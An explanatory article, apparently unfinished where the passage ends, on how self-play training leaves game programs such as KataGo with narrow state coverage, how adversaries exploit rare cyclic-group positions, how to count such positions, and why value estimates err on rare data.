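# Narrow state coverage in self-play and the unfamiliar positions adversaries reach

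## What self-play trains on and what it leaves out

In self-play, a game-playing program, or agent, learns by playing against current or recent copies of itself. It needs no human teacher or library of expert games. The backgammon program TD-Gammon reached a high level this way in the early 1990s. In 2017 DeepMind used self-play to build AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which overtook the best human players of Go and the best existing programs for chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

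An agent trained like this generates its own training data, so how it plays determines which positions it learns about. Its state coverage is the set of positions that occur in its training games and how often each one occurs. An opponent who plays differently can reach positions that almost never occurred in those games. A program far stronger than any human may make mistakes in these positions that a beginner would avoid.

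### One round of training

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the version of self-play that most later programs follow. Its main component is a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$, which takes a position $s$ and outputs a policy $\mathbf{p}$ and a value $v$. The policy gives a probability for each possible move. The value, also called the value estimate, predicts the game's result from that position as a number between −1 (a sure loss) and 1 (a sure win).

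The program does not simply play the policy's favourite move. It first runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each pass starts at the current position and walks down the tree. In the form that Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives for the Go program KataGo, the walk takes at each junction the move $c$ with the highest

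$$V(c) + k\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1+N(c)}$$

Here $V(c)$ is the average value estimate of the positions examined so far beyond $c$, $P(c)$ is the policy's probability for $c$, $N(c)$ is the number of earlier passes through $c$, and $k$ is a constant (1.1 in KataGo). When the walk reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it and the search adds it. Search effort is usually measured in visits, the number of positions the search examines before a move. AlphaZero used 800 visits per move in training.

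The second term is a bonus for moves the search has neglected, scaled by the policy. After 800 visits, an untried move has a bonus of about 6 if the policy gave it 20%, but about 0.03 if the policy gave it 0.1%. The search will pass over the second move unless its value looks almost as good as that of the best alternative. Training therefore adds random noise to the policy at the top of the tree. Wu noticed in informal tests that this was not always enough, because the search would stop exploring a good move suggested by the noise if the network's first evaluation of it was poor. KataGo therefore gives every such move it has tried a minimum number of visits.

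The program then picks its move according to the visit counts and repeats the process for the other side. The game runs from the starting position (in Go, normally an empty board) to its end, where the rules determine the result $z$. According to *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026), training labels every position in the game with this result, from the perspective of the player to move. A game of two hundred moves thus yields two hundred training examples for the value output but only one independent result.

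Last comes the update. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce

$$l = (z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is the distribution of search visits over the moves. The first term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result, the second pulls the policy towards the search's choices, and the third keeps the parameters small. The adjusted network plays the next games, and the cycle repeats.

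### KataGo

Most of the evidence on gaps in self-play comes from KataGo, a Go program written by David Wu. Its code, networks and much of its training data are public. The original 2019 training run took 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs. The program it produced beat ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reimplementation of AlphaZero, with about a fiftieth of the training computation.

KataGo's public run, in which volunteers' computers play the games, began on 28 November 2020. By November 2026 it had produced 106 million training games and 5.4 billion recorded positions, according to KataGo's training site. That is only about 50 positions per game, because KataGo searches most turns quickly and records only the turns it searches fully (a quarter of them in the 2019 run). In August 2026 the project began moving self-play from convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the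 board, to transformers, which can relate distant points directly. The attacks on KataGo published in 2023 and 2024 predate that switch.

### The training distribution

Suppose the training data hold $N$ positions and $n(s)$ of them are the position $s$. The training distribution is the share

$$d(s) = \frac{n(s)}{N}$$

Each position affects the update in proportion to its share of the training data. KataGo draws its examples from a moving window of recent positions, which by the end of the 2019 run held about 22 million of the 241 million recorded. The strange positions that the early, nearly random networks produced had long since dropped out.

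To see why $d$ is narrow, take a line of play consisting of moves $a_1,\dots,a_T$, with $s_t$ the position before move $a_t$. In self-play the probability of that line is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

and the same $\pi$, the network together with its search, supplies every factor. A line turns up regularly only if the program is fairly likely to choose Black's moves when it plays Black and White's moves when it plays White. Imagine a line that needs six moves from White, each of which the program would choose one time in twenty. Even if every other move were certain, the line would occur once in $20^6$, or 64 million, games. KataGo's whole public run would contain it once or twice. An outside opponent playing White can simply make those six moves, which sets the six factors to one. What remains is Black's half of the product, and Black's moves may be ones the program makes all the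 time.

The numbers in that example are invented, and they concern a single line. A broad kind of position can arise along a great many lines, so its total share may be much larger. This matters because "never seen before" is a useless test in Go. The game has roughly $10^{172}$ possible positions, and 5.4 billion is a vanishing fraction of that. Beyond the opening, almost every position in almost every game is new, and strong programs handle nearly all of them well because they resemble positions from training. The quantity to look at is the share of a whole kind of position $K$:

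$$d(K) = \sum_{s\in K} d(s)$$

An off-distribution position is one of a kind that rarely or never appears in the training games. This definition depends on how positions are grouped into kinds. Go players group them by named features, but a network may not have learned to group them the same way.

Designers of self-play systems know about the coverage problem. The textbook *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) lists the standard measures as a very large number of games (4.9 million for AlphaGo Zero), the search's look-ahead and noise at the root of the search tree. Wu went further with KataGo, with the stated aim of covering, among other things, positions from human games "that would not occur in self-play". KataGo varies the board size and the scoring handicap. It plays the opening moves, about 14 on average on a full-sized board, directly from the policy without search. About 5% of games give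 Black free extra moves, and another 5% contain an early move chosen from a handful of random ones. At 2.5% of positions, the program also tries an alternative move on a side branch, then extends a random quarter of those branches by one more move, and so on.

These measures widen $d$ near the paths the program already takes. A side branch that continues with probability one quarter at each step lasts ten more moves about once in a million tries. This kind of randomness will hardly ever produce a trap that takes an opponent a hundred moves to prepare.

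KataGo also records fewer positions from games it considers decided. It plays every game to the end, but once its search has put the losing side's chances below 5% for five turns in a row, it records positions with reduced probability, down to one in ten. AlphaZero would have resigned such games. Recording fewer positions is sensible if the game really is over, but if the program is wrong about who is winning, it also collects less of the evidence that would correct it.

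It is unclear how much of the problem comes from playing only against oneself. After ruling out convolutional design as the explanation, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) suggests self-play as a likely cause. Facing a single opponent of identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration and leave the network stuck with a way of judging positions that works only in games against itself. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, an earlier account of KataGo's development, discusses a famous Go problem that modern programs all failed and similarly notes that self-play on ordinary games makes a program very good at ordinary games.

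### The Go vocabulary

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, which is 19 by 19 in the full game. Stones never move, but they can be captured. At the end, each side scores the points it occupies or surrounds. The constructed 7 by 7 board below shows most of what the reader needs to understand the later evidence. X is Black, O is White and a dot is an empty point.

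```
. O O O O O .
O X X X X X O
O X O . O X O
O X O O O X O
O X O O O X O
O X X X X X O
. O O O O O .
```

Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, which survives or is captured as a whole. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and a group with no liberties left comes off the board. A group with one liberty is in atari, meaning the opponent can capture it on the next move. Black's sixteen stones form a single group in atari, and its last liberty is the empty point near the centre. White's eight inner stones are also in atari and share that liberty.

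The four empty corners are eyes, points that White's stones enclose so completely that Black cannot normally play there. Each white group along the edge touches two of them. Black would have to fill both to capture the group, but the rules allow neither move because a stone placed there would have no liberties. A group with two eyes is therefore permanently safe, or alive. A group that cannot escape capture is dead, even while it is still on the board. Judging whether a group is alive or dead, known as the problem of life and death, is much of the skill in Go because the answer may depend on a fight many moves long.

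Black's group is also a cyclic group, meaning its stones form a closed loop around an area that contains enemy stones. The game depends on who plays first at the empty point. If Black does, Black captures the eight white stones and the loop has room to make two eyes, which leaves Black with 25 of the 49 points. If White does, White captures all sixteen black stones and Black has nothing. In real games the loop is usually larger and less regular, and the game can be decided many moves before the capture.

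A ko is a position in which the players could capture and recapture a single stone forever, each time restoring the previous position, so the rules forbid immediate recapture. A superko rule extends the ban to any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board.

### Victims, adversaries and exploitability

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program that beats KataGo in most games, even when KataGo searches deeply enough to be superhuman. But the program loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by steering it into building a large cyclic group and then capturing that group.

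In such experiments, the victim is the agent under test, here KataGo, and the adversary is an opponent trained or coached specifically to beat that agent. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the amateurs, and the amateurs beat the adversary. Wang and colleagues treat this circular result as a sign of a specific weakness. If the adversary also beat everyone else, it might simply be a better player than KataGo.

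Exploitability puts a number on the weakness. It is how much a best-responding opponent gains against a strategy beyond the value of the game under perfect play:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\sigma}\,u(\sigma,\pi) - v^{*}$$

where $u(\sigma,\pi)$ is the average result for an opponent playing $\sigma$ against $\pi$, and $v^{*}$ is what that opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1, since paper wins every time. A player who chooses at random with equal chances has an exploitability of 0. Nobody can compute the maximum for a game as large as Go. An adversary's results give a lower bound on it, because the best response does at least as well as any opponent that anyone has found. A failed search for an adversary gives no such bound in the other direction.

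It was reasonable to expect the number to be small. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy with zero exploitability, although the proofs assume conditions that no practical training run on Go can meet. An agent that always plays itself should also come across any exploit that is easy to find.

Vetting such an agent starts with counting how often positions of a suspect kind occur in its training games. If they are rare, the next questions are why the value estimates would go wrong there, when networks cope with most new positions, and how to test a network on them directly. A bad estimate does little harm if play never reaches the position, so it also matters whether an opponent can force such positions, both in Go and in poker, where the unfamiliar element may be only the size of a bet. The possible remedies are recognising an unfamiliar position during the game, adding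 the missing positions to training, and starting from human games in the hope of wider coverage. For each of these questions, it is worth checking whether the answer rests on a published count or on an expert's estimate.

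## Counting how often a kind of position occurs

There appears to be no published count of how often large cyclic groups occur in self-play or human games. The best available figure is an estimate by David Wu, KataGo's author, that they come up naturally in less than 0.1% of games. A count is feasible because KataGo's self-play games and more than 100,000 professional games are public, and a short program can find the loops. Deciding exactly what to count and how many games to search is harder.

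### Defining the shape

Closed loops of stones appear in nearly every game of Go, because eight stones around a single point make one. In an online discussion of the attack in early 2023, Wu excluded these small rings. He expected them to cause no trouble, since a few layers of the network can cover the whole shape and the rings are common in the training games. A contributor to the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS* suggested a workable limit of counting only loops that divide the board into two regions, each with a significant number of enemy stones.

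Wu compared positions in which a closed loop of stones traps an enemy group with positions in which the surrounding ring has a gap but the trapped stones still cannot escape. KataGo consistently misjudged the closed loops and handled the broken rings well. Surrounding stones is routine in Go, so a count of surrounded groups would be a poor measure of how often the network encounters the positions it misjudges.

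Wu's estimate also leaves out cyclic groups that are strong or alive for other reasons. If a group has two ordinary eyes somewhere along the loop, a network that misreads the loop will still give the right answer, so training on such positions does little to teach it about loops.

### A program that finds loops

A flood fill, the method behind the paint-bucket tool in drawing programs, can do most of the work. It starts at one point and spreads to neighbouring points until walls stop it. The detector treats each group on the board as follows:

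1. Add a border of empty points around the board, so that 19 by 19 becomes 21 by 21.
2. Take the group off the board and turn the points it occupied into walls.
3. Start a flood fill in a corner of the border. Let it spread to all eight neighbours of each point, across empty points and stones of either colour, stopping only at the walls.
4. Collect the points that the fill did not reach, which lie inside a loop, and divide them into connected regions.
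5. Keep the group if one of these regions has at least $m$ points and at least $k$ enemy stones.

The border is there because groups often run from one edge of the board to another. Such a group cuts off a corner without forming a loop, and the fill can go around its end through the border.

The detector finds one loop on the 7 by 7 board in the previous section. Black's sixteen stones block the fill, which reaches every other point except the nine in the middle. Eight of those nine points hold white stones.

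No standard values exist for $m$ and $k$, but the loops that adversaries have built against KataGo give some guidance. Tseng and colleagues describe one adversary whose trapped stones formed a small diamond, close to the smallest group that works. Another mostly built loops about six points by six. Thresholds of four enemy stones and five points would catch both, while a threshold of ten enemy stones would miss the diamond. Since the choice is partly arbitrary, it would be best to report counts for several thresholds.

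#### Diagonal links and missing stones

The fill spreads diagonally because stones that touch only at a corner are not connected in Go. If it moved only along the lines, it could not pass between two such stones, and the detector would count a ring with a diagonal break as closed. Wu's harmless comparison positions include such rings, so the detector would mix positions KataGo misjudges with ones it handles well.

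The strict version has the opposite fault. It examines one group at a time, so it misses loops made of several groups that the opponent cannot separate in practice. One adversary that Tseng and colleagues trained induced its victim to build a large loop containing bamboo joints, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a one-point gap. If the opponent plays on one of the two empty points between the pairs, the owner connects them by playing on the other. The adversary eventually threatened to split one of these joints, the victim filled the gap to connect it, and the adversary then captured the entire loop. The strict version would have missed this loop for most of the game.

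A second, looser count can therefore merge groups before the fill. It treats the points inside a bamboo joint as walls, joins stones that touch diagonally, and lets the fill move only along the lines. On the 7 by 7 board it finds a second loop, formed by White's four edge groups, which touch diagonally at the corners and together encircle all of Black's stones. Those white groups are already alive, so the looser count also includes more positions that may not matter, and it should be reported alongside the stricter one.

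If a loop is missing one stone, the flood fill leaks through the gap and the detector reports no loop, though the next move may close it. To count these near-loops, the detector can try a stone on each empty point next to the group and record any new loops that form. Near-loops should have their own column, because KataGo's misjudgement tends to disappear when the loop is open. They are still worth counting because the search may look ahead to the closed loop and evaluate it, but if the players never complete the loop, the value output is never trained on a game result for that position.

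#### Filtering and checking

The flood fill does not determine whether a group is safe. A simple test can rule out the clearest cases, which are groups that would survive even if their owner passed on every turn. The remaining groups require a judgement of life and death. Using KataGo for this would be circular, since its evaluation of cyclic groups is in doubt. A Go expert could check a random sample of the groups the detector finds and estimate what share are unsafe.

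The detector must run on every position of a game, because a loop disappears once the opponent captures it. Tseng and colleagues mapped the shapes their adversaries produced by taking the board at the moment of capture. That suits games the adversary won, but a count of natural play must also include loops that were never captured. Only the group that has just gained a stone can close a new loop, so each move requires just one fill and a check on the loops already found. For 100,000 games of 250 moves, the fills would cover about 11 billion points, which an ordinary computer can manage.

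### Games, positions and training rows

"How often" can refer to three different rates:

$$r_{\text{game}}=\frac{\text{games with a case}}{\text{all games}},\qquad r_{\text{pos}}=\frac{\text{positions with a case}}{\text{all positions}},\qquad r_{\text{row}}=\frac{\text{training rows with a case}}{\text{all training rows}}$$

A training row is one recorded example. The game rate measures how often the situation arises at all, and the row rate measures how much of the training data concerns it.

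The rates can differ widely. Suppose that 0.1% of games contain a large loop, that the loop stays on the board for 40 moves, and that games last 250 moves. Then the position rate is $0.1\% \times 40/250$, or 0.016%. If KataGo recorded every position with the same probability, the row rate would be the same. But KataGo records a smaller share of positions from decided games, which can lower the row rate, because a program that wrongly evaluates its cyclic group as alive may well treat the game as decided. At the lowest recording rate, one position in ten, the row rate falls to about 0.0016%, roughly a sixtieth of the game rate.

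Wu switches between these units. His figure of under 0.1% refers to games. In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, he wrote that a simple method of judging groups that fails on large loops works on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games. If the first figure is right, the second is very conservative, because a loop is on the board for only part of a game. He added that many of the groups on which the method fails turn out to be alive anyway. Positions that would correct the network are therefore even rarer.

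KataGo's game files need to be sorted by board size and starting position before they can be used to measure how often cyclic positions arise naturally. Only 53.6% of recent games use the full 19 by 19 board, according to Tseng and colleagues, and the rest use smaller boards, down to 7 by 7, where a large loop hardly fits. The project also starts 14% of its games from custom positions that ordinary self-play seldom reaches. Since December 2022 these have included cyclic positions, at first in 0.08% of games. That is close to Wu's upper figure for natural cases, so a count that included both could be nearly double the natural rate.

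### How many games to search

Suppose someone searches $n$ games and finds no cases. If the true game rate is $p$, the chance of that is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Finding no positions of a given kind in 3,000 games gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.1% on the share of games that contain one. The true share could still be 0.05% or zero.

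Measuring the rate takes many more games. If a kind of position turns up in $k$ games, the 95% margin of error is roughly $1.96/\sqrt{k}$ as a fraction of the estimated rate, so 100 cases give a margin of about 20%. If the position occurs in 0.1% of games, collecting 100 cases takes about 100,000 games.

| True rate per game | Games without a case needed to exclude this rate | Games needed for about 100 cases |
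|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 1 million |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 10 million |

Smaller samples can still give a rough order of magnitude. For example, five cases in 10,000 games imply an estimated rate of 0.05%, with a 95% interval from about 0.016% to 0.12%.

These formulas treat each game as one independent observation. Positions from the same game are not independent, because a loop that lasts 40 moves would be counted 40 times. If 100 games supply 40 positions each, entering 4,000 into the formula instead of 100 gives a margin of 3% when the real one is 20%. Games played by the same network also share its habits, so the sample should draw on many stages of the training run.

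KataGo's public run is large enough for every row of the table. Collections of professional games are smaller. *Database of Go Games* offers more than 88,888 games for download, and Go4Go's *Go Games* held 126,084 in March 2026. A kind of position that occurs in 0.1% of games would appear in about a hundred games in either collection. One that occurs in 0.01% would appear in about nine games in the first and thirteen in the second, and the margin of error would be more than 50% in both.

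### The evidence on cyclic groups

Wu qualified his estimate with "probably" and gave two reasons for it. One is that, as far as he could tell, a notable case appears only every few years in top human professional tournaments and leagues, and Go commentators treat it as news when it does.

KataGo's public training run was changed so that a few tenths of a percent of its games started from positions with cyclic groups already on the board. Within two months, the network's policy and value outputs had changed dramatically in many of these positions and were still improving. Wu inferred that cyclic groups must have arisen naturally in far fewer than a few tenths of a percent of games, since the network had not learned from those cases.

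This is reasonable but indirect, because the added positions differ from natural ones in more than their number. The games begin with the loop in place, often in the middle of a fight that depends on it, whereas a natural loop may form late or make no difference to the result. A few tenths of a percent of well-chosen positions could therefore teach the network more than the same share of natural ones. The response shows that natural play supplied too few useful examples, but not how often loops occurred. Wu was over 70% confident in the general explanation, a combination of network design and scarce data.

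Human records contain scattered cases, many of which involve false eyes. A false eye is a point that looks like an eye, but the opponent can threaten some of the stones around it and force the owner to fill it in. Normally it does not help a group live. In a loop, however, the stones on either side of the point may connect around the loop, and then the false eye can work as a real one. Players call a group that lives this way a two-headed dragon.

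*False eyes and snakes* lists five professional games with such a group, from 1967, 1969, 1988, 2016 and 2019. Landman's mathematical treatment of eyes calls these positions extremely rare in actual play and gives a game involving Hotta Seiji as an example. That game appears to be the 1988 game already listed, so it probably adds no new case.

The reaction to the 2016 game between the Korean professionals Kim Jiseok and Choi Cheolhan fits Wu's remark about news. In a review for the European Go Federation, Lin (2016) told readers that most of them would never see the shape in their own games. A contributor to the forum thread *Okjib hwal(Korean term for living without 2 complete eyes)* described watching it with professionals and strong amateurs, and called it truly amazing.

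These five games are not enough to establish a rate. The list is not presented as complete, and it covers only groups that lived because of the loop, leaving out loops that the opponent captured, which matter most here. The games do disprove a claim in the OGS thread that cyclic positions never occur in human games, and they can serve as test cases for a detector. In the 1969 game, the relevant stones form a single connected group, which the strict version should find. In the 1967 and 1988 games, the loops consist of separate groups that meet at the false eyes, so only the looser version is likely to find them.

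#### Splitting the records by date

Games played by humans no longer reflected only natural play once the attack on KataGo became known. *Human games*, a page by the researchers behind the attack, reports that one of them, Kellin Pelrine, used it to beat a top bot on the KGS Go server in 14 of 15 games. Participants in the OGS thread said that players on the Fox server were using it too. A collection that includes online games from early 2023 onwards therefore contains loops that people built on purpose. Tournament games between professionals probably contain fewer, but the years before 2023 should still be counted separately.

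Cyclic starting positions entered KataGo's training run in December 2022, so their natural rate should be counted in self-play games from before that date. Leaving out later games that begin from such positions does not fully solve the problem, because a network that has learned to evaluate loops may produce them more or less often in its ordinary games. The earlier data are plentiful enough to use alone. According to Tseng and colleagues, the last network from before the change was trained on about 3.06 billion rows of data.

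### Long repetition cycles

Professional Go does have a reliable count of another rare event, games that end as "No Result" because a position repeats. With several kos on the board, players can capture in rotation and return to an earlier position without breaking the basic ko rule. Japanese rules have no superko rule, which would forbid this, so the game ends as "No Result" if neither player can stop without a serious loss.

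*Quadruple Ko* quotes official figures from the Nihon Ki-in, the main Japanese professional association. The association recorded 19 such games among 168,813 between July 1924 and June 2007. The 24th came in April 2015, which made the rate one in 8,261 games, or 0.0121%. The 95% interval, based on 24 cases, is about 0.008% to 0.018%.

Rare cases are easily misreported, even when they are as well documented as these. Eleven of the 24 games involved four kos, ten involved three, one involved five, and two involved "eternal life", a different repeating shape. Quadruple ko therefore occurred about once in 18,000 games. But an article from the GoGoD game archive, which John Fairbairn quotes in the forum thread *A double ko seki in a game between two professional 9-dans*, appears to apply the combined figure of one in 8,000 to quadruple ko.

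According to the same article, a Japanese magazine reported a quadruple ko from 1977 as the first in official play, although there had been others in 1963 and 1974. Nobody published the 1974 game until 1989. A quadruple ko annuls the game, so people present are unlikely to miss it, but the official result doesn't show whether a cyclic group occurred. If commentators lost track of quadruple kos, their memory is a poor basis for counting cyclic groups, and the count will usually be too low.

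Wu's remark about professional games, taken at face value, implies a rate well under 0.1%. The two official statements imply that the Nihon Ki-in recorded about 3,800 games a year between 2007 and 2015. One notable case every three years would then be about one in 11,000 games, similar to the rate of "No Result". Unnoticed cases would raise this estimate, and counting games from other countries would lower it. The estimate covers only human professionals, and KataGo may form loops more or less often.

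Repetition is easy to count in self-play records. In the forum thread *Long cycles in AI play?* (2021), Wu described long cycles as still fairly rare in AI play and suggested searching KataGo's game files for the result "Void". A rate based on that search should cover only games played without a superko rule. The files have no equivalent label for cyclic groups, which may be part of the reason nobody has counted them.

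### Superko, the Flying Dagger and common patterns

No one has published a count of positions in which the superko rule changes the result, either. Wu has said only that the choice between versions of the rule makes no difference in 99.9...% of positions, without specifying how many more nines follow. That figure is per position, so it can't be compared directly with his estimate for loops.

Counting these positions by their appearance would also overstate how well training covers them. In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones and superko then blocks its recapture. The same local shape is fairly common in ordinary games, but it is usually harmless there because the moves came in a different order. The detector would have to replay the preceding moves and check whether superko forbids the recapture.

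Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger is a notoriously difficult sequence of opening moves in a corner, and early versions of KataGo played it badly. The project corrected this by manually setting some training games to start from positions in the sequence. Tseng and colleagues trained their own Go program by a similar method but without those positions. Their program lost a game to the professional Ryan Li after misplaying the Flying Dagger, then won the next game, in which Li agreed to avoid it. This is only one loss, but it suggests self-play alone still gives too little practice in the sequence. Counting how often the sequence occurs in self-play would be simple, because a program can match the moves directly. As with loops, no published figure seems to exist.

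The most detailed published data on pattern frequency in self-play concern Leela Zero, an open-source Go program that learned the same way as AlphaZero. 361points' *Patterns And Their Evolution Over Time In Leela-Zero Training Games* (2018) took up to 1,000 training games from each of about 110 successive versions and extracted patterns from the 9 by 9 corners of the board. Each pattern had between 2 and 12 stones and no outside stones touching it. Rotations, reflections and colour swaps counted as the same pattern.

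Patterns became much rarer further down the list. The most common one, which usually comes from an early invasion of the corner, reached about 5% of all patterns in one version. The thousandth, an odd move on the extreme corner point, appeared about once in 250,000 patterns in fairly recent versions. The author attributes most of those appearances to the random moves that Leela Zero added to the first 30 moves of its training games.

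Frequencies also changed a great deal during training. One standard corner formation rose to 2% of patterns in one version and then gradually declined. Another pattern was somewhat popular in early versions and disappeared from later ones. A rate from one stage of training may therefore be badly wrong for another, and an average over the whole run can hide the fact that a kind of position no longer occurs in the latest networks' games.

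The survey cannot measure how often large loops occur. Even the tightest loop around four enemy stones takes twelve stones, making sixteen in all, which exceeds the survey's limit of twelve. Its sample would also have been too small to measure their frequency well. It covered at most 110,000 games across all versions, about enough to measure a rate of 0.1% to within 20%. At that rate, 1,000 games from a single version would contain one case on average, and more than a third of versions would show none by chance.

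## Why value estimates go wrong where data are missing

KataGo handles most new positions, so rarity alone does not make a value estimate wrong. A rare kind of position becomes a blind spot when patterns that work elsewhere give the wrong answer there and training does not correct the error. This can happen in several ways, which need different fixes.

### The small weight of rare positions

Training minimises an average over the recorded positions. If $e(s)$ is the squared error of the value estimate at position $s$, and $d(s)$ is again its share of the training data, the value part of the loss is

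$$L=\sum_s d(s)\,e(s)$$

Suppose a shape appears in 0.05% of recorded positions and the network gets every one of them completely wrong. If results range from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, each of these positions has a squared error of 1, so the shape adds only 0.0005 to the mean squared error. Lowering the squared error by 0.001 on half of all positions would reduce the mean as much as learning the shape perfectly.

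A network with unlimited capacity, data and training time could fit every position separately, so the weighting would not affect its estimates. The estimate with the lowest expected squared error at each position is the average result from that position, whatever its weight. A real network uses the same parameters for all positions. At 0.05%, the shape appears in one training example in 2,000. If a simple rule is right on the other 1,999, training will tend to keep that rule unless the network can easily learn the exception.

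KataGo has trouble with large loops, Wu suspects, because counting a loop's liberties correctly would use more of the network's capacity, and be harder to learn, than the simple method that works on almost all other groups. Small rings are worth learning partly because the network needs to recognise them anyway to count eyes. Whether the network learns a feature therefore depends less on how often the feature appears than on how much learning it reduces the total loss.

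Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, measured how value error varies with how often a position occurs, using AlphaZero agents of different sizes in four board games. They ranked positions from most to least frequent and found that frequency fell roughly in inverse proportion to rank, a pattern known as Zipf's law. In Connect Four, where players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four, the value error rose steadily with rank.

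Neumann and Gros also compared the estimates with exact results from a solver, a program that works out perfect play, and the error still tended to rise as positions became rarer. This is surprising because the rarer positions come later in the game and should be easier, and the time the solver needed fell exponentially with rank.

There are two reasons for caution. A position that is easy for a solver may still be hard for a network, which must evaluate it without looking ahead. Rarer positions also differ from common ones in ways other than frequency. Neumann and Gros cite an experiment that directly changed how often positions from human chess games appeared in training. Networks trained with every distinct position appearing equally often were better at solving chess puzzles than networks trained on the natural frequencies.

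A larger network does not always help. In Oware, a seed-capturing game, many games end in the same few nearly empty positions, so these positions are common in the training data. Larger networks evaluated them better than smaller ones did, but the search could already handle these endings easily. The larger networks evaluated the openings, which mattered most for winning, worse than the smaller ones did, and beyond a certain size they played worse overall. Neumann and Gros suggest that the large networks first learned the openings and later forgot them, because the results of early positions keep changing as the agent improves.

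### Labels from games between copies

The value output learns from the results of games that the program plays against itself. Suppose Black has a loop that White could capture, but both copies evaluate it as safe. White plays elsewhere, and Black doesn't defend the loop. The loop survives, Black wins, and every position in the game is labeled as a win for Black, so the next update strengthens the mistaken evaluation.

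The network may still be predicting its training games accurately. With the same program $\pi$ playing both sides, the value output learns to estimate

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,z \mid s,\ \pi \text{ plays both sides}\,]$$

Against an outside opponent, the result under that opponent's best play matters, and it can differ greatly from the average result in self-play. Suppose Black wins if the loop survives and loses if it doesn't, and White finds the capture in a share $q$ of self-play games. If a win is labelled 1 and a loss −1, Black's average label is $1-2q$. When White finds the capture in 5% of games, the average is 0.9. A network that fits its data perfectly will treat Black as almost certain to win, even though Black loses to anyone who knows the capture.

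Search can break this cycle. The rules remove captured stones from the board, so a search that reaches the capture does not have to rely on a mistaken estimate of whether the group is alive. The mistake lasts only if the search rarely reaches the capture, because it is many moves away or because the policy gives its first moves a low probability. Once a few games end in a capture, training on their results lowers the value estimate, which makes the search more likely to examine the capture in later games.

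This argument is based on how the training works, and nobody seems to have published a count of wrong labels for cyclic positions in KataGo's games. KataGo improved quickly on cyclic starting positions, which suggests that the blindness was only partial, since many of those games must have ended with the right result. Wu noted that some cases seemed harder to learn than others.

How to repair such a gap depends on its cause. If the only problem is that the positions carry too little weight in training, more examples will help. But if both copies of the agent keep missing the same capture, more examples will repeat the same wrong label, and the missing moves have to come from a deeper search, a different opponent or a person.

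In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) compared game results with perfect play in two games that a computer can solve, Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square of a rectangular grid and removing it along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever takes the poisoned top-left corner loses.

In 60 recorded Connect Four games between copies of trained AlphaZero networks, a solver found 814 positions in which the player to move was losing. That player went on to win in 117 of them (14%), so labels taken from the game results would have been wrong for those positions. In Chomp, the share was 3% on a 9 by 10 board and 4% on a 10 by 11 board.

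These figures show that self-play results can mislabel positions, but not that a shared blind spot was the cause. An opponent that misses a win in one game may find it in the next, and a label averaged over many games would then be less misleading than one from a single game. Testing for a blind spot would require replaying the same positions many times to see whether the opponent misses the win every time. The count also leaves out lost positions that ended in a draw and won positions that the player went on to lose, so the total share of wrong labels may be higher.

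### Learning from the network's own estimates

Many other learning algorithms do not wait for the final result. In Q-learning, the network estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After a single step, which earns a reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, training moves the estimate towards the target

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

where $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that discounts later rewards. Using one estimate as the target for another is called bootstrapping.

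Taking the maximum in this formula tends to select estimates that are too high. Suppose ten actions are available in the next state, all worth exactly 0, and the network's estimates have independent random errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 0.31 on average. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, this error enters the target for the previous state, then the one before that, and if the data never include the overrated action, no observed result corrects it.

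*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) named the resulting mistakes extrapolation error and lists the weighting problem described above as one cause. Training weights errors by how often each situation appears in the data, which may differ greatly from how often the new agent will meet it.

Their main experiments used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop. An agent learned from a fixed set of recorded steps without controlling the robot itself. Its algorithm, DDPG, trains a value network together with a policy network that picks actions with high estimated values. The data came from another DDPG agent under three conditions:

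- **Final buffer:** a million steps recorded over a whole training run, with strong random noise added to the actions to make them varied.
- **Concurrent:** two agents learned from the same data at the same time, but only one of them controlled the robot.
- **Imitation:** a million steps from an agent that was already skilled.

The agent that learned only from recordings did much worse in all three conditions than the agent that collected the data. Its value estimates were unstable or grew without limit. When trained on the expert data, it soon began choosing actions the expert had never taken, because it overestimated their values, and it failed to learn the task.

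The concurrent condition is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and the same data. When the agent in control overrated an action, it tried the action and recorded the disappointing result. The other agent could not test its own mistakes, and it did worse in every trial even though its data were just as plentiful and varied.

#### Batch-constrained Q-learning

Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy was to take the maximum only over actions that appear in the data. If $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of recorded state-action pairs, the target becomes

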